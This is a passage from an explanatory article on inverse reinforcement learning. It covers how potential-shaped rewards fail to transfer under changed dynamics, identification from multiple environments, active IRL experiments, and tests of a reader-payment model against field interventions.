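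Suppose driver A gets a reward of −1 for light braking, and the next state is worth 10 to her after a smooth merge and 4 after a hesitation. A rival reward function gives her +1.77 for light braking, subtracts 4 from every reward in the state after a smooth merge, and adds 2 to every reward in the state after a hesitation, so both next states are worth 6.

| Reward | Immediate reward for braking | Value after a smooth merge | Value after a hesitation | Braking when 80% merge smoothly | Braking when 30% merge smoothly |
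|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | −1 | 10 | 4 | 85% | 22% |
| Rival | 1.77 | 6 | 6 | 85% | 85% |

On the original road, the two rewards predict the same choices in every state. But under the rival reward, A enjoys braking and doesn't care whether B merges. If a shorter ramp reduces the chance of a smooth merge to 30%, the rival reward's prediction is badly wrong.

In general, the rival reward differs from A's by a potential Φ, shaped with the old transitions T. Under new transitions T', its error in valuing an action is

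γ Σ_s' [T'(s, a, s') − T(s, a, s')] Φ(s')

Here Φ is −4 after a smooth merge and 2 after a hesitation, so the error is 0.99 × [(−0.5) × (−4) + 0.5 × 2] = 2.97. The prediction would still be correct after any change that left the average potential of the next state the same.

Even with the right reward, the analyst couldn't predict the 22% without knowing that the chance of a smooth merge is now 30%. A model-free fit replaces T with recorded next states, which were all drawn from the old T, so the new transitions have to come from a simulator, a trial or an explicit model. Rawat and Rust also conclude that predictions under changed dynamics still need model-based methods.

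The prediction also assumes that A knows about the change. Until she notices that fewer drivers merge smoothly, she may keep braking 85% of the time.

### Observing the expert in several environments

Recordings from both roads would distinguish A's reward from the rival. The log-odds of braking fall from 1.71 on the first road to −1.26 on the second, a drop of 2.97. Since the chance of a smooth merge falls by 0.5, the difference in value between a smooth merge and a hesitation must be 2.97/(0.99 × 0.5) = 6. The analyst can calculate this without an anchor, provided that A's reward and everything after the merge are the same on both roads.

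Cao and colleagues generalize this calculation. For each environment, the soft Bellman equation gives the reward in terms of the expert's policy and the unknown state values. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

log π(s, a) − log π̃(s, a) = γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') V(s') − V(s) − γ̃ Σ_s' T̃(s, a, s') Ṽ(s') + Ṽ(s)

The tilde marks the second environment. The merging model would have 6,250 such equations for 2,500 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. A different discount factor can serve the same purpose as different transitions.

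The estimate is less precise when the environments are similar. With 100 decisions on each road, the estimated difference of 6 has a standard error of about 0.7. If the second road had a 78% chance of a smooth merge instead of 30%, the standard error would be about 19, even though the equations would still have a unique solution. For this reason, Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the equations.

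An analyst may not need to identify the whole reward. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when the reward is only partly identified. Rawat and Rust add that later work found such conditions insufficient with finite data, which fits the example of two similar roads.

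In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where the expert demonstrates next. It first cycles through a list of environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would depend most strongly on the combinations of weights that are still uncertain.

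In the listed environments, the loss from using the estimated reward is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. An unlisted environment may depend on a combination of weights that can't be estimated from any of the listed ones, and more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and then faced 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst loss relative to the expert's own policy, multiplied by 100:

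| Method | Training environments all differ by similar amounts | Some alike, others very different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several environments rather than one. Choosing them actively matters more when some are nearly redundant. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's choices, so a reward doesn't necessarily transfer better than a policy.

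In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert could reach none of the goals. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all squares without goals are worth the same.

The best-performing version has no guarantee, because the proof requires the initial cycling. The tests also used small problems, linear rewards and a known β. The method has to solve for the best policy in every environment, so it is a way to collect better data when a good simulator exists. An analyst studying freeway traffic would have to look for existing ramps that differ in the right ways.

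### A test against a real intervention

Whether a reader of serialized fiction pays for an episode depends heavily on the future. A reader may wait until a dull episode becomes free, or pay for it to reach a better one. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) fitted an adversarial IRL model to 15 months of reading and payment data from one platform, according to the abstract in Lee's *Selected Abstracts*. They found two main groups, readers who tend to pay and readers who tend to wait.

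The model fixes the reward for quitting at zero. This is more plausible than assuming a reward for one of driver A's manoeuvres, but what a reader gives up by continuing may still vary. For example, if more people have something better to do in summer, the model could assign lower rewards to episodes published then, even if readers enjoy them just as much.

The econirl documentation reports a test of this type of estimator on an artificial version of the problem with 61 states and known rewards. The test measures regret, the reward lost by acting on the estimated reward instead of the true one. The largest regret was 0.007 after removing an action, 0.015 after changing a reward and 0.119 after changing the transitions. The three changes may not be equally large, but the ranking is what the theory would predict.

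Lee, Sudhir and Wang use the fitted rewards to predict that free access can increase a reader's later purchases. They also predict that the platform would earn more by charging for its most engaging episodes and giving away weaker ones. A good fit to past reading doesn't confirm these forecasts.

A field experiment can test a fitted reward. The analyst fits the reward using only the control group, applies the treatment group's new rules to the model, and compares the predicted change in behaviour with the actual one. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006 with a school subsidy in Mexico. Rawat and Rust report that both Todd and Wolpin's model and the serialized-fiction model accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed.

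This is better evidence than any check on the original log, but how strictly it tests the reward depends on the intervention. If an experiment changes only a price, rewards that differ by potential shaping still predict the same response, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the anchor is right. Changing how long readers must wait for a free episode alters the transitions, so a wrong anchor could produce a wrong prediction. Rawat and Rust don't say which rules the fiction experiment changed or how large the prediction errors were.
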